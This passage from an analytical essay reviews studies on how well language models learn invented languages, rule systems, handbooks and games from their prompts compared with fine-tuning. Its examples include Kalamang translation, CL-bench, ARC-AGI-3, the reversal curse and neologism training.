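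Byrnes answered that a chain of thought just adds a little more text to the textbook in the context, and the model still has only one forward pass to process it all. If the helpful sentence is "you can think of a matrix as a linear transformation", the textbook probably contained it already.

This is a good objection to a chain of thought that only repeats or paraphrases the book. It is much less convincing when the model derives something new. From the definitions above, a little algebra gives

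a◆b = 2(2a + b) + b = 4a + 3b

a★b = 4(4a + 3b) + 3b = 16a + 15b

Once the second line is in the context, a later pass can work out 3★1 as 48 + 15 without looking up ◆ or ◇. The model has replaced a definition that takes many steps to unpack with one that takes very few. Anderson's composition gives people a similar shortcut, but the model's shortcut is a line of text. A longer chain of thought can therefore make a subject easier for the model to read, and the model can choose which shortcuts to derive for the current problem.

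Deriving a formula can save many tokens. If the stack of operations continued in the same way, the tenth would take 512 applications of ◇. At ten tokens per application, one answer would take about 5,000 tokens. Nine short derivations like the ones above would instead give the formula 2⁵¹²a + (2⁵¹² − 1)b, which the model could use for every later problem.

However, ★ is unusually easy to simplify because it reduces to multiplication and addition. Byrnes's argument is strongest for concepts whose shortest useful description still mentions several other new concepts. Even in linear algebra, a model could do a lot with plain arithmetic. For example, an eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and arithmetic is enough to check that the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) stretches (1, 1) to (3, 3). Proving something new about eigenvectors in general would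 be harder to reduce to arithmetic.

Recognition is also harder than calculation to replace with written steps. Before a model can write down how a concept helps with a problem, some computation within a single pass has to lead it to mention that concept. The model could instead check whether each concept in the textbook applies. For a textbook with 200 concepts, at 50 tokens per check, this would take 10,000 tokens, which is practical. Checking every pair would take 995,000 tokens, almost all of a million-token window, and checking every combination of three would take about 66 million. Byrnes accepts that a model could do anything through its context "in a trivial sense", by following the rules of a general-purpose computer one step at a time without understanding what it was computing. Exhaustive checking is a similar method, and it quickly becomes impractical as the combinations get larger.

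Another of Byrnes's readers pointed out that written text can carry only limited information. A token from a vocabulary of the usual size carries at most 16 to 18 bits, whereas the internal state behind it consists of thousands of numbers. Attention can still read that state, but only in layers above the one that produced it, so the early layers of the next pass get little beyond the word itself. A different design could let the first layer read the last layer's output for the previous token. One commenter on the essay mentioned research on models that pass a list of numbers from step to step instead of a word.

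The reader who defended chains of thought agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test, but thinks reinforcement learning could make models much better at explaining new concepts to themselves, for example by trying several explanations and going back to the one that works.

Written reasoning can also reduce accuracy. When Lepori and colleagues limited Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning on the grid and line tasks, its accuracy often fell. But when they turned reasoning off for Gemini 2.5 Flash, its accuracy often rose, sometimes by a lot. They speculate that Flash then had to rely on its internal representation of the words, which may have been better than what it would have written about them.

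## Learning invented languages, notations and rule systems from a prompt

A little-known language is a natural test of what a model can learn from its context, because linguists write grammar books for readers who don't know the language. Researchers have also tested models on invented languages, fictional laws and games without instructions. Scores range from under 1% to almost 100%, partly because the tests differ so much in how new their material is. Byrnes's argument depends on ideas that familiar terms can express only at enormous length, so a model that can handle new names for old ideas, or new combinations of familiar ones, does not yet answer it.

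### A language from one grammar book

In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested models on Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in eastern Indonesia. It has almost no presence on the web, so models could have learned practically none of it in training. They put material from a linguist's grammar into the prompt, asked for translations, and scored them with chrF, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a correct one. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

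Context windows soon grew large enough to hold all the material. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 the whole grammar, a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences, and reported that the model translated into Kalamang about as well as the person had. This sounds a lot like a frozen model learning a new subject from a textbook.

Seth Aycock and colleagues then investigated which parts of the book had helped, in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* They separated the translated example sentences from the grammatical explanations and found that almost all of the improvement came from the examples. A summary of the language's grammatical features did help with other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was grammatical. For translation, though, the models seem to have relied less on applying rules than on retrieving solved cases, as people do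 in Logan's theory of skill.

This is still learning from context, because the weights did not change. But most Kalamang words are new names for things that English also names, and the grammar describes how to combine them in terms linguists use for thousands of other languages. A model trained on a lot of linguistics already had the concepts it needed.

### Languages that go against habit

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could follow plain-English descriptions of several fictional languages without seeing any examples. They were testing a strong version of the "stochastic parrot" view, which holds that models can only reuse superficial patterns in their training text, such as which words tend to appear near each other. The fictional languages combine features that are rare in real languages with some that no known language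 has, so the familiar way to continue a sentence is often wrong.

The rules are of three kinds. The first tests whether a model uses something because the instructions call for it, not just because the prompt mentions it. The second requires irrelevant material where ordinary text would stay on related meanings. The third requires a kind of translation that preserves the relations in the original but looks nothing like English.

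The models were GPT-4o, OLMo, a version of Llama not trained as an assistant, and Qwen with and without written reasoning. Each produced 50 outputs per rule, from prompts in up to three wordings. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly.

Zimmerman and colleagues claim only to have proved that such cases exist, which takes only a few clear successes. The prompts contained no examples to copy, so the models must have used the descriptions. The Kalamang results had left in doubt whether models were doing this. But the models still tended strongly towards ordinary text, and performance varied a lot between them. The languages also had to be simple enough to describe in a prompt to a reader who knows only English, so their rules are mostly odd combinations of familiar ideas.

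Tests with pictures show more directly how an old meaning can interfere with a new one. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, generated images of 90 objects and gave each an invented name. Thirty were familiar things, such as a chair renamed "blomwich". Another 30 were hybrids, such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and 30 were meant to resemble nothing that exists. They showed a model an object with its name, along with four other captioned pictures, and then asked it to name the same object in an altered picture.

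All five models used the invented name least often for the familiar objects and most often for the completely new ones. "Blomwich", the invented name for a chair, should have been the easiest concept to learn, because the models already knew what a chair was and only had to attach a new word to it. Using the usual name instead is a minor error, and children also resist giving a second name to something they can already name. So the difficulty of a new term depends on whether it contradicts what a model already knows, as well as on how unfamiliar the idea is. This could matter in science, where people often give old words new meanings, as physicists did with "work" and "mass".

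The models also applied the new names too widely. Tür and colleagues collected 2,400 judgments from 30 people on whether an altered object should keep its name, and the models accepted many objects that people rejected. Changes of shape affected the models' judgments more than changes of texture did, as was true for people, so the models had learned roughly the right concept. Three of the five models were small open ones and none was recent, so newer models may do better.

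### Copying an example or combining two definitions

A correct answer does not always show that a model has applied a rule, because copying a similar example often gives the same answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task in which the two methods give different answers. Each prompt defines four endings for made-up words, shows three of the four ways to combine them, and asks for the fourth:

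| Description and word | Form |
|---|---|
| small dap | dap-il |
| big trum | trum-or |
| one fen | fen-um |
| many pab | pab-nak |
| small one gib | gib-il-um |
| small many vok | vok-il-nak |
| big one zud | zud-or-um |
| big many wug | ? |

Combining the definitions of "big" and "many" gives the answer *wug-or-nak*, while copying the nearest example, "big one zud", gives *wug-or-um*. The words and endings change in every prompt, so a model can't have learned them in training.

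Yang and colleagues measured a model's preference from the probabilities it gave to these two answers:

P(copy) = p(copied form) / [p(copied form) + p(correct form)]

For example, if a model gives the copied form a probability of 2% and the correct form 6%, P(copy) is 2/8, or 0.25. Of 17 models, six scored at least 0.70, meaning they mostly copied. Eight scored 0.30 or less, meaning they mostly combined the definitions, and the other three fell in between. Size did not explain the difference. Pythia-12B, with 12 billion weights, copied, while Qwen3-1.7B, with fewer than 2 billion, combined the definitions.

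Yang and colleagues tested which words in the prompt the answers depended on by blocking attention from the answer to selected words. In the Pythia models that copied, blocking the *-um* in the nearest example changed the result about twice as much as blocking the word "many" in the question. In models that combined, blocking "many" had several times the effect of blocking *-um*.

The researchers also replaced a model's internal representation of the requested word with one from a prompt that asked for the opposite. If the prompt had already shown the form that matched the new request, every model tended to switch to it. If it had not, the Pythia models rarely produced that form. These models had evidently processed the question but could not build the answer from its parts, which resembles the failures of models that represented a hidden grid without using it.

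Versions of OLMo-2-7B saved during its training show how the ability develops. Between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens of training, the question began to influence the answer more than the nearest example did. By then the model could already repeat the requested word, give each ending on its own, and produce the combinations it had seen. But it did no better than guessing at picking the correct form out of four until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could not reliably write the form unaided until about 3.6 trillion. Of 16 other series of saved models, only four ended clearly above chance.

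Yang and colleagues then tried to teach the skill to models that lacked it. Training on another billion tokens of natural text in which writers define a term and then use it made no difference. A penalty almost eliminated the models' attention to the copied ending, but they still could not write the correct form. Training on synthetic documents that contained definitions of endings, followed by questions about them, did work. Exercises based on real documents taught a model to follow a prompt that gave category labels new meanings, but did not improve its performance on the endings.

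Both sides of the dispute can cite these results. The endings existed only in the prompt, and eight frozen models used them correctly in a combination nobody had shown them. However, the skill of combining definitions was in the weights and took a great deal of training. This is roughly the division that the commenter proposed in hoping that reinforcement learning could teach models a general skill of learning from context. But the skill that Yang and colleagues taught was not very general, since practice with labels did not carry over to endings. The models in these training experiments had at most about 8 billion weights, so the findings may not apply to the largest models.

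The task only requires combining two definitions once, and the definitions use new names for the familiar ideas of size and number.

### From single rules to handbooks

CL-bench tests models on much larger bodies of unfamiliar material. Dou and colleagues had specialists write 500 contexts and a total of 1,899 tasks about them. Each context and its tasks took about 20 hours to prepare. One context is a manual for programming an invented drone delivery service. Others contain a new programming language, altered mathematical definitions, or measurements of electrons moving through a magnetic field. About half of the tasks build on the solutions to earlier tasks about the same context.

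GPT-5.1, which could solve almost none of the tasks without their contexts, solved 23.7% with them. This was the best result among the ten models that Dou and colleagues tested. The average was 17.2%. The table compares GPT-5.1 with DeepSeek V3.2, which did worst overall:

| What the model must do | Tasks | Average input in tokens | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason with specialist knowledge | 663 | 8,300 | 25.3% | 13.6% |
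| Apply a system of rules | 566 | 12,200 | 23.7% | 13.8% |
| Carry out a procedure | 471 | 8,500 | 23.8% | 14.2% |
| Find laws in data or work in a simulation | 199 | 16,700 | 18.1% | 8.0% |

Scores varied widely by kind of rule. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks on laws and regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%, but most models solved fewer than 15% of the tasks on mathematical formalisms. Dou and colleagues explain that the legal rules resemble a reference manual, in which a model has to find the relevant provision and apply it. Models did much worse when they had to give legal advice, which requires weighing evidence and principles in a complicated case. Qwen 3 Max, for example, scored more than 25 percentage points lower.

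Byrnes would expect this pattern if models can look things up in a text but have trouble thinking with several of its concepts at once. A proof in an unfamiliar formalism usually needs many definitions together, while a question about a regulation may need only one. But the specialists created some of the contexts by changing existing definitions in science and mathematics. A model may have failed on those because it kept using the old definition, as with the chair called "blomwich", rather than because it couldn't handle the new one.

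Dou and colleagues also conclude that finding a law in data is harder than applying a stated one. Models averaged 11.8% on the tasks in the last row of the table, about six points below the other rows. GPT-5.1's results complicate this conclusion. It solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, well above its overall score, but only 16.8% of those based on observational data. Most models solved fewer than 11% of the tasks set in simulations. The tasks in the last row also had the longest contexts on average, which may explain some of the gap between that row and the others.

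Most models solved between 25% and 35% of the tasks when the context had fewer than 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% when it had more than 32,000, which is about 3% of a million-token window. Longer documents presumably describe more complicated systems, so length is not the only cause of the decline. Even so, there was no sign that these models could handle a textbook just because it fitted in the window.

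More written reasoning helped only modestly, though it should have helped a lot if the models simply lacked computation. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Kimi K2 gained 5.7 points, but GPT-5.2 gained nothing on several kinds of task and got worse on some. This is weak evidence against the idea that extra reasoning can make up for missing fluency. However, the comparison covers only two settings, and the benefit tended to be larger for long contexts, where models should need it most.

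### Why a low score is hard to interpret

CL-bench gives a model credit for a task only if it meets every requirement, so a model can understand most of a context and still get no credit. Tasks have 16.6 requirements on average and as many as 114. If a model had a 90% chance of meeting each of 17 requirements, independently of the others, it would solve the task about 17% of the time (0.9¹⁷). Real failures tend to occur together, so the average score of 17.2% doesn't imply a 90% success rate per requirement, but it also doesn't mean that the models learned 17% of the material.

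In the drone manual example, a user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods in gusting wind and told the model to skip the safety checks by calling a function that does not exist. Gemini 3 Pro refused to call the function because it was not in the manual. But its alternative plan left out the compulsory airspace request, the drone's number and the destination. It met two of the four requirements and scored zero. It had learned something from the manual, but not enough to be relied on to run the deliveries.

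Some of the requirements have little to do with learning. Depending on the model, 33% to 46% of failures involved a format error, meaning that the answer broke explicit instructions about how to present it. An answer could contain several errors, so these figures don't measure how many answers failed on format alone. The test's public code, Tencent Hunyuan's *CL-bench*, also excludes a model's reasoning from the grading, so a model gets no credit for correct reasoning that it leaves out of its answer.

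In 55% to 66% of failures, the model ignored something in the context, and in 60% to 66% it used something in the context wrongly. Higher-scoring models tended to ignore less, but they misused the context about as often as lower-scoring models did. This suggests that models have improved more at finding the relevant passage than at using it.

Dou and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks. The specialists who wrote the contexts already knew the answers, and outsiders might lack the background to follow the material. Without a human score, it is hard to say whether 23.7% is poor. An intelligent newcomer given an hour with a 60-page manual would probably also miss a few of 17 requirements.

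The ten models all date from 2025. Epoch AI tracks results for newer ones from the test's public leaderboard.

### Practice that stays in the notes

*From Context to Skills* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for frozen models to practise on the contexts in CL-bench. One copy of the model reads a context and writes practice problems, along with criteria for marking them. Another copy tries to solve them, and a third marks the answers. Further copies examine the failures, identify what the solver missed in the context, and rewrite a short set of notes for the next round. Whenever the solver does well, the copy that writes the problems gets advice on making them harder.

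With no changes to the models' weights and no correct answers provided, the notes raised GPT-5.1's score from 21.1% to 25.8%, GPT-5.2's from 18.2% to 21.4%, and GPT-4.1's from 11.1% to 16.5%.

Too much practice could make the notes worse. As the rounds went on, the problems became more extreme, and the notes filled with advice for strange cases. Si and colleagues therefore saved one hard and one easy problem from each round where they could, and tested every version of the notes on all of them. They calculated (problems solved + 1) / (problems + 1) for each group, multiplied the two results, and kept the version with the highest product. With five problems in each group, a version with three hard and five easy problems solved scores 4/6 × 6/6 = 0.67, while one with four hard and three easy problems solved scores 5/6 × 4/6 = 0.56.

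Byrnes objects that a chain of thought only adds a little more text to the textbook. The notes did only that, since everything in them came from the context or from the model's reasoning about it, but they still helped. A pioneer in a new field could also write such notes alone, unlike the solved examples that helped models use a hidden grid.

However, the gains were only three to five points, and GPT-5.1 still failed about three quarters of the tasks. Some of the gain may have come from reminders about format or procedure rather than a better grasp of the concepts. A person who had practised with a manual for several rounds would expect to improve more.

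### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, the player faces an unfamiliar game without a manual. The player has to try actions and figure out from the results how the game works and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games.

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, 0.50%. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16% for Anthropic's newer model, which also completed five public demonstration games that no model had beaten before. On 3 September, ARC Prize reported a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

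That last score comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the context. Only the standard score can be compared with those of other companies' models. But better handling of the context added 37 percentage points without any change to the model's weights.

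This is strong evidence that models can learn without changing their weights. The foundation does not publish the games it uses for scoring, and the prompt does not explain their rules. A model therefore has to learn anything specific to a game while playing it, from its own actions and their results, and keep that knowledge in its context. CL-bench gave models a written text to learn from, whereas here the model has to find the regularities, choose its own experiments, and act on the results.

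Much of the difficulty of the games seems to have been in choosing the experiments. According to ARC Prize, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on the games but, at the same level of reasoning effort, solved 88.3% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which the solver infers a rule from a few worked examples. By July, a leading model was good at inferring an unstated rule when somebody else had selected the evidence. The open models' scores of around 40% on hidden grids were a poor guide to how well a leading model could do this.

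Training probably explains much of the improvement between March and September, since each higher score on the standard harness came from a new model with new weights. A developer could study the 25 public games, easily build thousands more in the same style, and train a model on them by reinforcement learning. The model might learn what sort of objects such games contain, and that it helps to try each control once and watch what moves. It would then only have to find out which of these familiar elements were present in a new game and how they combined.

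Even then, the results would be meaningful, because a model trained in this way has learned in training how to learn a game but still learns each game in its context. Byrnes claims more broadly that no training can teach a frozen model to substitute for continual learning. The ARC-AGI-3 results are evidence against that claim over the length of one game. They are much weaker evidence about a century of work, in which each discovery depends on earlier ones. Byrnes could also reply, as he did about *Algorithm distillation*, that working out one more game of a known type is much easier than learning how to work out a new type.

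The games are also new mainly in how they combine familiar things. The foundation says that people solve every game, and they can do so without special knowledge, so the games require only ideas that people already have or can form quickly. Most players would fail a game that required the equivalent of a course in linear algebra.

### Ideas that need a stack of other ideas

None of these tests clearly reaches the kind of novelty that Byrnes has in mind. The mathematical formalism tasks in CL-bench are the most likely exception. They include constructing proofs in systems that the specialists invented or altered, where new concepts can build on other new concepts through several levels. The low scores fit his prediction that models would "crash and burn" on material like this. But Dou and colleagues compared results by subject, length and reasoning effort, not by how many of the new concepts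 depended on one another, so a formalism with 30 separate definitions would count as the same kind of task as one whose 30 definitions build on each other.

The tasks that build on earlier ones come closer to a research programme, in which each result supports the next. Unlike a discoverer, though, a model working on the later tasks can rely on standard solutions to the earlier ones, so a mistake in the second step need not ruin the fifth.

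A fairer test would keep the length of the text and the number of definitions fixed and vary only how many layers deep the definitions build on one another. In a shallow version, ten new operations would each use only ordinary arithmetic. In a deep version, each would use the one before, as ★ uses ◆ and ◆ uses ◇. If models did equally well on both, the layering would not be the obstacle. If their scores fell with depth no matter how much they wrote, that would support Byrnes. The operations would also have to be ones that can't be simplified the way ★ was.

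Such a test may be hard to write at scale. Specialists spent 20 hours on each CL-bench context, which is enough time to rearrange familiar concepts but probably not to invent many new ones that build on each other. Mathematicians took many decades to develop linear algebra, and its concepts are useful together because people kept the ones that worked and dropped the rest. Byrnes's proposal to remove linear algebra from the training data avoids this difficulty, but it would require training a large model from scratch.

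## The same knowledge given in a prompt and given by training

Tests that use invented languages and handbooks measure how much a model can learn from a prompt, but a low score doesn't show that training would have worked better. Byrnes's argument implies that it would, because it depends on a thousand correct uses of a concept helping a model more in training than in its context. Several research groups have tested something close to this by giving a model the same new material either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then asking the same questions. When the amount of material is small, models have usually done better with it in the prompt.

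### Facts that models learn in one direction

Interest in the comparison grew out of a failure of training. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) made up facts about imaginary celebrities, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, wrote each fact in 30 ways, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the sentences. Given a description, the model could supply the name 96.7% of the time if the training sentences had put the description first, but never if they had put the name first. In the second case, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models, more data and extra examples of facts in both orders did not help.

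A model that has the sentence in its prompt can reverse it easily. This is probably because ordinary training adjusts the weights to predict later words from earlier ones. Training on "Uriah Hawthorne composed" makes the title more probable after the name, but doesn't make the name more probable after the title. When the sentence is in the context, attention can find the title and retrieve the name next to it.

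Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on questions about 1,000 real celebrities. It answered correctly 79% of the time when asked for a celebrity's parent, but only 33% of the time when given the parent and asked for the celebrity. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name Tom Cruise as her son. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training data contained, and OpenAI may have trained it not to discuss private people.

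The reversal curse depends on how developers train a model. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained with a different objective, scored about 80% on a reversed task where Llama scored 0%, and that a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly improved performance on reversal tasks by training models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the order reversed but names kept whole. They argue that without such measures the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts appear too rarely in the data to be stated in both directions.

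So the curse is a fault of ordinary next-token training, and knowledge in the weights need not have it. People have a milder version. For example, the LISP students who practised reading code gained much less skill at writing it.

### The same invented facts in both places

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) studied this contrast in a controlled experiment in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They mainly tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model, on material that could not have been in its training data.

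One dataset contained 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten training examples. The model then had to choose whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. Another dataset contained 69 pairs of premises. For instance, the model had to conclude from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp.

The largest set described a whole system of categories. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, along with their properties, and replaced the nouns, adjectives and verbs with nonsense words. They wrote 2,200 short articles about the renamed categories. For example, "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes", and "mammals are warm-blooded" became "abmes are rony". A reader who learns both facts can infer that gruds are rony. The wrong answer choices were true of something else in the system, so the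 model couldn't succeed by picking a word that looked familiar.

Lampinen and colleagues scored the model by which answer it rated most probable. The model could not write a chain of thought, so any advantage of the prompt over training had to come from processing the prompt alone.

The fine-tuned model again scored almost 0% on reversed questions about the imaginary celebrities from *The Reversal Curse*, while the model with the data in its prompt got nearly everything right. The prompted model also did much better on the syllogisms, and better by a smaller margin on the nonsense comparisons and the system of categories.

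However, fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals within the system of categories, probably because other facts pointed to the same answer. For example, a model that has learned that eagles have wings could also use that fact to infer that eagles are birds. This suggests that training on a connected subject may work better than training on isolated facts, which would support Byrnes's claim about connected subjects.

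The hardest questions were about categories for which the data gave only the parent category, so the model had to infer everything else from that one link. Putting the data in the prompt helped very little on these questions. A smaller version of the model, with 8 billion weights, did worse on syllogisms when the data was in the prompt than after fine-tuning. The model's performance from the prompt also fell significantly when the researchers gave the imaginary celebrities nonsense names.

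### Adding the model's own inferences

Lampinen and colleagues then asked whether training could work as well as prompting if the model first worked out what its data implied. They had a language model write down what followed from each sentence. Given "trillips are taller than zax", it might write "zax are shorter than trillips". They also put the whole data set in the model's context and asked it for inferences that linked one document to the others. Then they fine-tuned the model on the original data and these inferences.

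With the additions, fine-tuning matched prompting on the imaginary celebrities and often beat it on the other tests. The additions only stated explicitly what the original data already implied, so a model no longer had to work out a connection when asked about it.

These results don't clearly support either side of the dispute. After fine-tuning, the model could repeat the sentences but couldn't answer questions that a reader of the page could answer at once. If fluency means being able to use knowledge flexibly, storing a text in the weights does not provide it. But the results don't clearly show that context is enough either, because the model often did best with nothing in its context, after training on inferences that somebody had already drawn.

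For his half of the problem, Byrnes can reasonably reply that 30 rewordings of one sentence are not 30 proper uses of it. The added inferences are much closer to the use he has in mind. But a model produced them by reading the data in its context, so the method can only store what a model can already work out from a prompt.

### Practice with a made-up procedure

Facts are only part of what a scientist has to learn, so Lampinen and colleagues also invented a procedure. They called it taking the "derivatoid" of an expression, because it resembles taking a derivative in calculus. The derivatoid of *bˣ* is *xᵇ*, and the derivatoid of sin(*x*) is meep(*x*). For a product of two expressions *u* and *v*, with derivatoids *du* and *dv*, the rule is

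derivatoid of *u* × *v* = *v* × *u* + *du* × *dv*

The derivatoid of 35ˣ × sin(*x*) is therefore sin(*x*) × 35ˣ + *x*³⁵ × meep(*x*). The model received solved examples, either in its prompt or in fine-tuning, but not these rules. It had to handle combinations that the examples left out.

With few examples, prompting gave better results than fine-tuning. As the number of examples grew, fine-tuning results kept improving while prompting results hardly changed. Byrnes's argument depends on this pattern, in which additional practice helps more in training than in the context. Human practice would also suggest it.

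Lampinen and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. They scored each answer by how much text it shared with the correct one, so an answer that was mostly right could receive some credit. The model may also have stopped improving after a few examples in the prompt because there were only a handful of rules to learn. Written reasoning might have helped it state and apply those rules. Its answers improved when the researchers fine-tuned it on eight examples that named the types of expression involved, such as "an exponential function multiplied by a trigonometric function", before giving the answer. They did not improve in the same way when the description came after the answer, which suggests that part of the benefit came from having the description in the context when the model answered.

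### Rereading and self-testing

Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, made the comparison with 75 invented news items in mathematics, coding, scientific discoveries, records and current events. Each item had five questions about its consequences. In one item, mathematicians have defined the "addiplication" of *x* and *y* as (*x* + *y*) × *y*, and the answer to a question about the addiplication of 3 and 4 is 7 × 4 = 28. They used open models from the Qwen 2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights.

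Models with at least 3 billion weights usually answered well when the news was in the prompt, but they answered poorly after fine-tuning on the news item alone. The two smallest sizes had trouble even when the news was in the prompt.

Park and colleagues then had each model prepare its own study material by paraphrasing the news, writing out its implications, or questioning itself. For self-questioning, the model wrote questions about the news in one conversation and answered them in another, where it could read the news. The researchers then trained it on the questions and answers without the news. After studying addiplication, for example, a model might train on the question "What is the addiplication of 2 and 5?" and the answer 35.

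Self-questioning worked best, and in mathematics and coding it brought the larger models almost to the level they reached with the news in the prompt. A wider gap remained in the other subjects. Paraphrasing did little for the 14-billion-parameter model whose progress the researchers followed in detail. Berglund and colleagues had also found that rewording a fact 30 times did not help a model recall it in reverse.

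A student who rereads a definition ten times, or copies it out in other words, may be able to recite it and still fail the exercises. Park and colleagues took their idea from research showing that people remember new material better when they rehearse it, rephrase it and explain it to themselves. In terms of Anderson's theory of knowledge compilation, exercises, unlike rereading, make the learner carry out the action that practice later makes direct. The comparison is limited because a student learns while working on an exercise, whereas a model's attempt changes nothing until someone trains it on the result. The model also has the material in its context when it answers.

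### Why a definition can get in the way

Park and colleagues found that when each training example began with the news and then gave a question and answer, the model learned almost nothing that it could use later without the news. They call this contextual shadowing.

Their explanation is that training changes a model in proportion to how badly it predicts the text. Suppose a model gives the answer 28 a probability of 5% without the definition and 95% with it. The training signal that raises its score for the right answer is proportional to one minus that probability, so it is 19 times weaker with the definition (0.05) than without it (0.95). When the model can already get the answer from its context, training does little to store the concept in its weights. Lampinen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a model on documents to which they had added inferences. The model learned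 more if they split the documents into separate sentences.

Textbooks are prone to this problem because they define a term and then use it. A model trained on Byrnes's textbook of an alien science, one chapter at a time, might learn the definitions but few of the skills that the worked examples were supposed to teach. The problem is smaller for an established subject such as linear algebra, because thousands of papers mention matrices without defining them, so a model in training has to supply the meaning itself. For a science with only one textbook, somebody would have to write such papers.

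In most runs, training also made the model worse for a time at answering with the news in its prompt, even as it got better at answering from its weights. Longer training often reversed the decline, but Park and colleagues could not identify the cause. Developers can't assume that training a model on a new subject will leave its existing abilities intact.

### One new word

A third method, between prompting and ordinary training, makes a very small change to the model. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. They trained only the list of numbers that represents the word before the first layer and left every other weight unchanged. Unlike ◇, a word trained this way has its meaning from the first layer.

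They taught the model words for seven kinds of answer, including short, flattering and deliberately wrong ones. Each word had 2,100 training examples, which added a request such as "Give me a ~foo answer" to an ordinary question and supplied an answer of that kind. For five of the words, they also tried teaching the concept in the prompt, using ten questions, each followed by one answer that fitted the word and one that did not.

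The table shows how far each model moved from Gemma's ordinary behaviour (0%) towards the behaviour in the training examples (100%). A score above 100% means that the model went further than the examples.

| Concept | Gemma, trained word | Gemma, ten examples | Gemini 2.5 Flash, ten examples | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 71% | 82% | 90% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 13% | 140% | 83% |
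| Flattery | 103% | 30% | 109% | 107% |
| Refusal | 95% | 67% | 110% | 109% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 49% | 41% | 40% |
| Average | 101% | 46% | 96% | 86% |

Training worked far better than prompting for Gemma. But with ten examples in the prompt and no training, the two larger models came close to trained Gemma's performance, or passed it, on most of the concepts. A small model's need for training is therefore weak evidence of whether a large one needs it. The comparison for Gemma is also uneven, since the prompt had ten examples and training used 2,100. The models may have scored low on giving wrong answers because developers train them heavily to give right ones.

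Concepts such as flattery were not new to the models. Because everything else was frozen, the trained word could only direct Gemma to abilities it already had. Hewitt and colleagues showed this by asking Gemma to define its new words, which it could often do without having been trained on a description. They had another model condense Gemma's answers into a written instruction for each word, then replaced the word in the prompt with that instruction. Across all seven concepts, the trained words scored 92% on average and the instructions 83%, so most of what training had put into the numbers could be expressed in text.

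The exception was "like", for which the trained word scored 103% and Gemma's description scored 32%. This is a small example of tacit knowledge in a model, though it is tacit only for Gemma, since anyone else could write "use the word *like* as often as possible".

Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for a concept that is harder to put into words, namely answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to the usual answer. The model produced such answers 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt and 67% of the time with the trained word. For short answers, the five examples did better, by 92% to 74%. When asked for answers that were short, full of numbers and more probable all at once, the model scored 0.48 with trained words and 0.39 with examples, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Training seems to have helped most with the concept that was hardest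 to state, as Lee's argument about hunches would predict, but the word was again trained on many more examples than the prompt contained.

### Learning one thing after another

A discoverer has to keep learning without losing earlier knowledge. Continual learning researchers used to concentrate on changes to the weights, but the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) also treats prompts, stored memories and libraries of skills as places where learning can happen.

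*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on one small model, Qwen3-8B, with written reasoning switched off. Two of the methods revise a prompt or a set of notes, and most of the others change the weights. In one experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, and then about biology, with 500 training examples for each task.

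GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites the prompt, raised performance on the finance questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain had disappeared after the biology stage. A form of fine-tuning that keeps the model close to its previous behaviour was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

That fine-tuning method did badly when facts changed. After training on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, the model's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to about 0.15. GEPA learned the changed facts best, but its score on the unchanged ones also fell, from 0.32 to 0.26. Reinforcement learning handled the changes better than the other training methods but failed on a task with noisy feedback, predicting share prices from company reports. On that task, the two methods that revised prompts also got worse at predicting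 future years, while the cautious form of fine-tuning reached about 62%.

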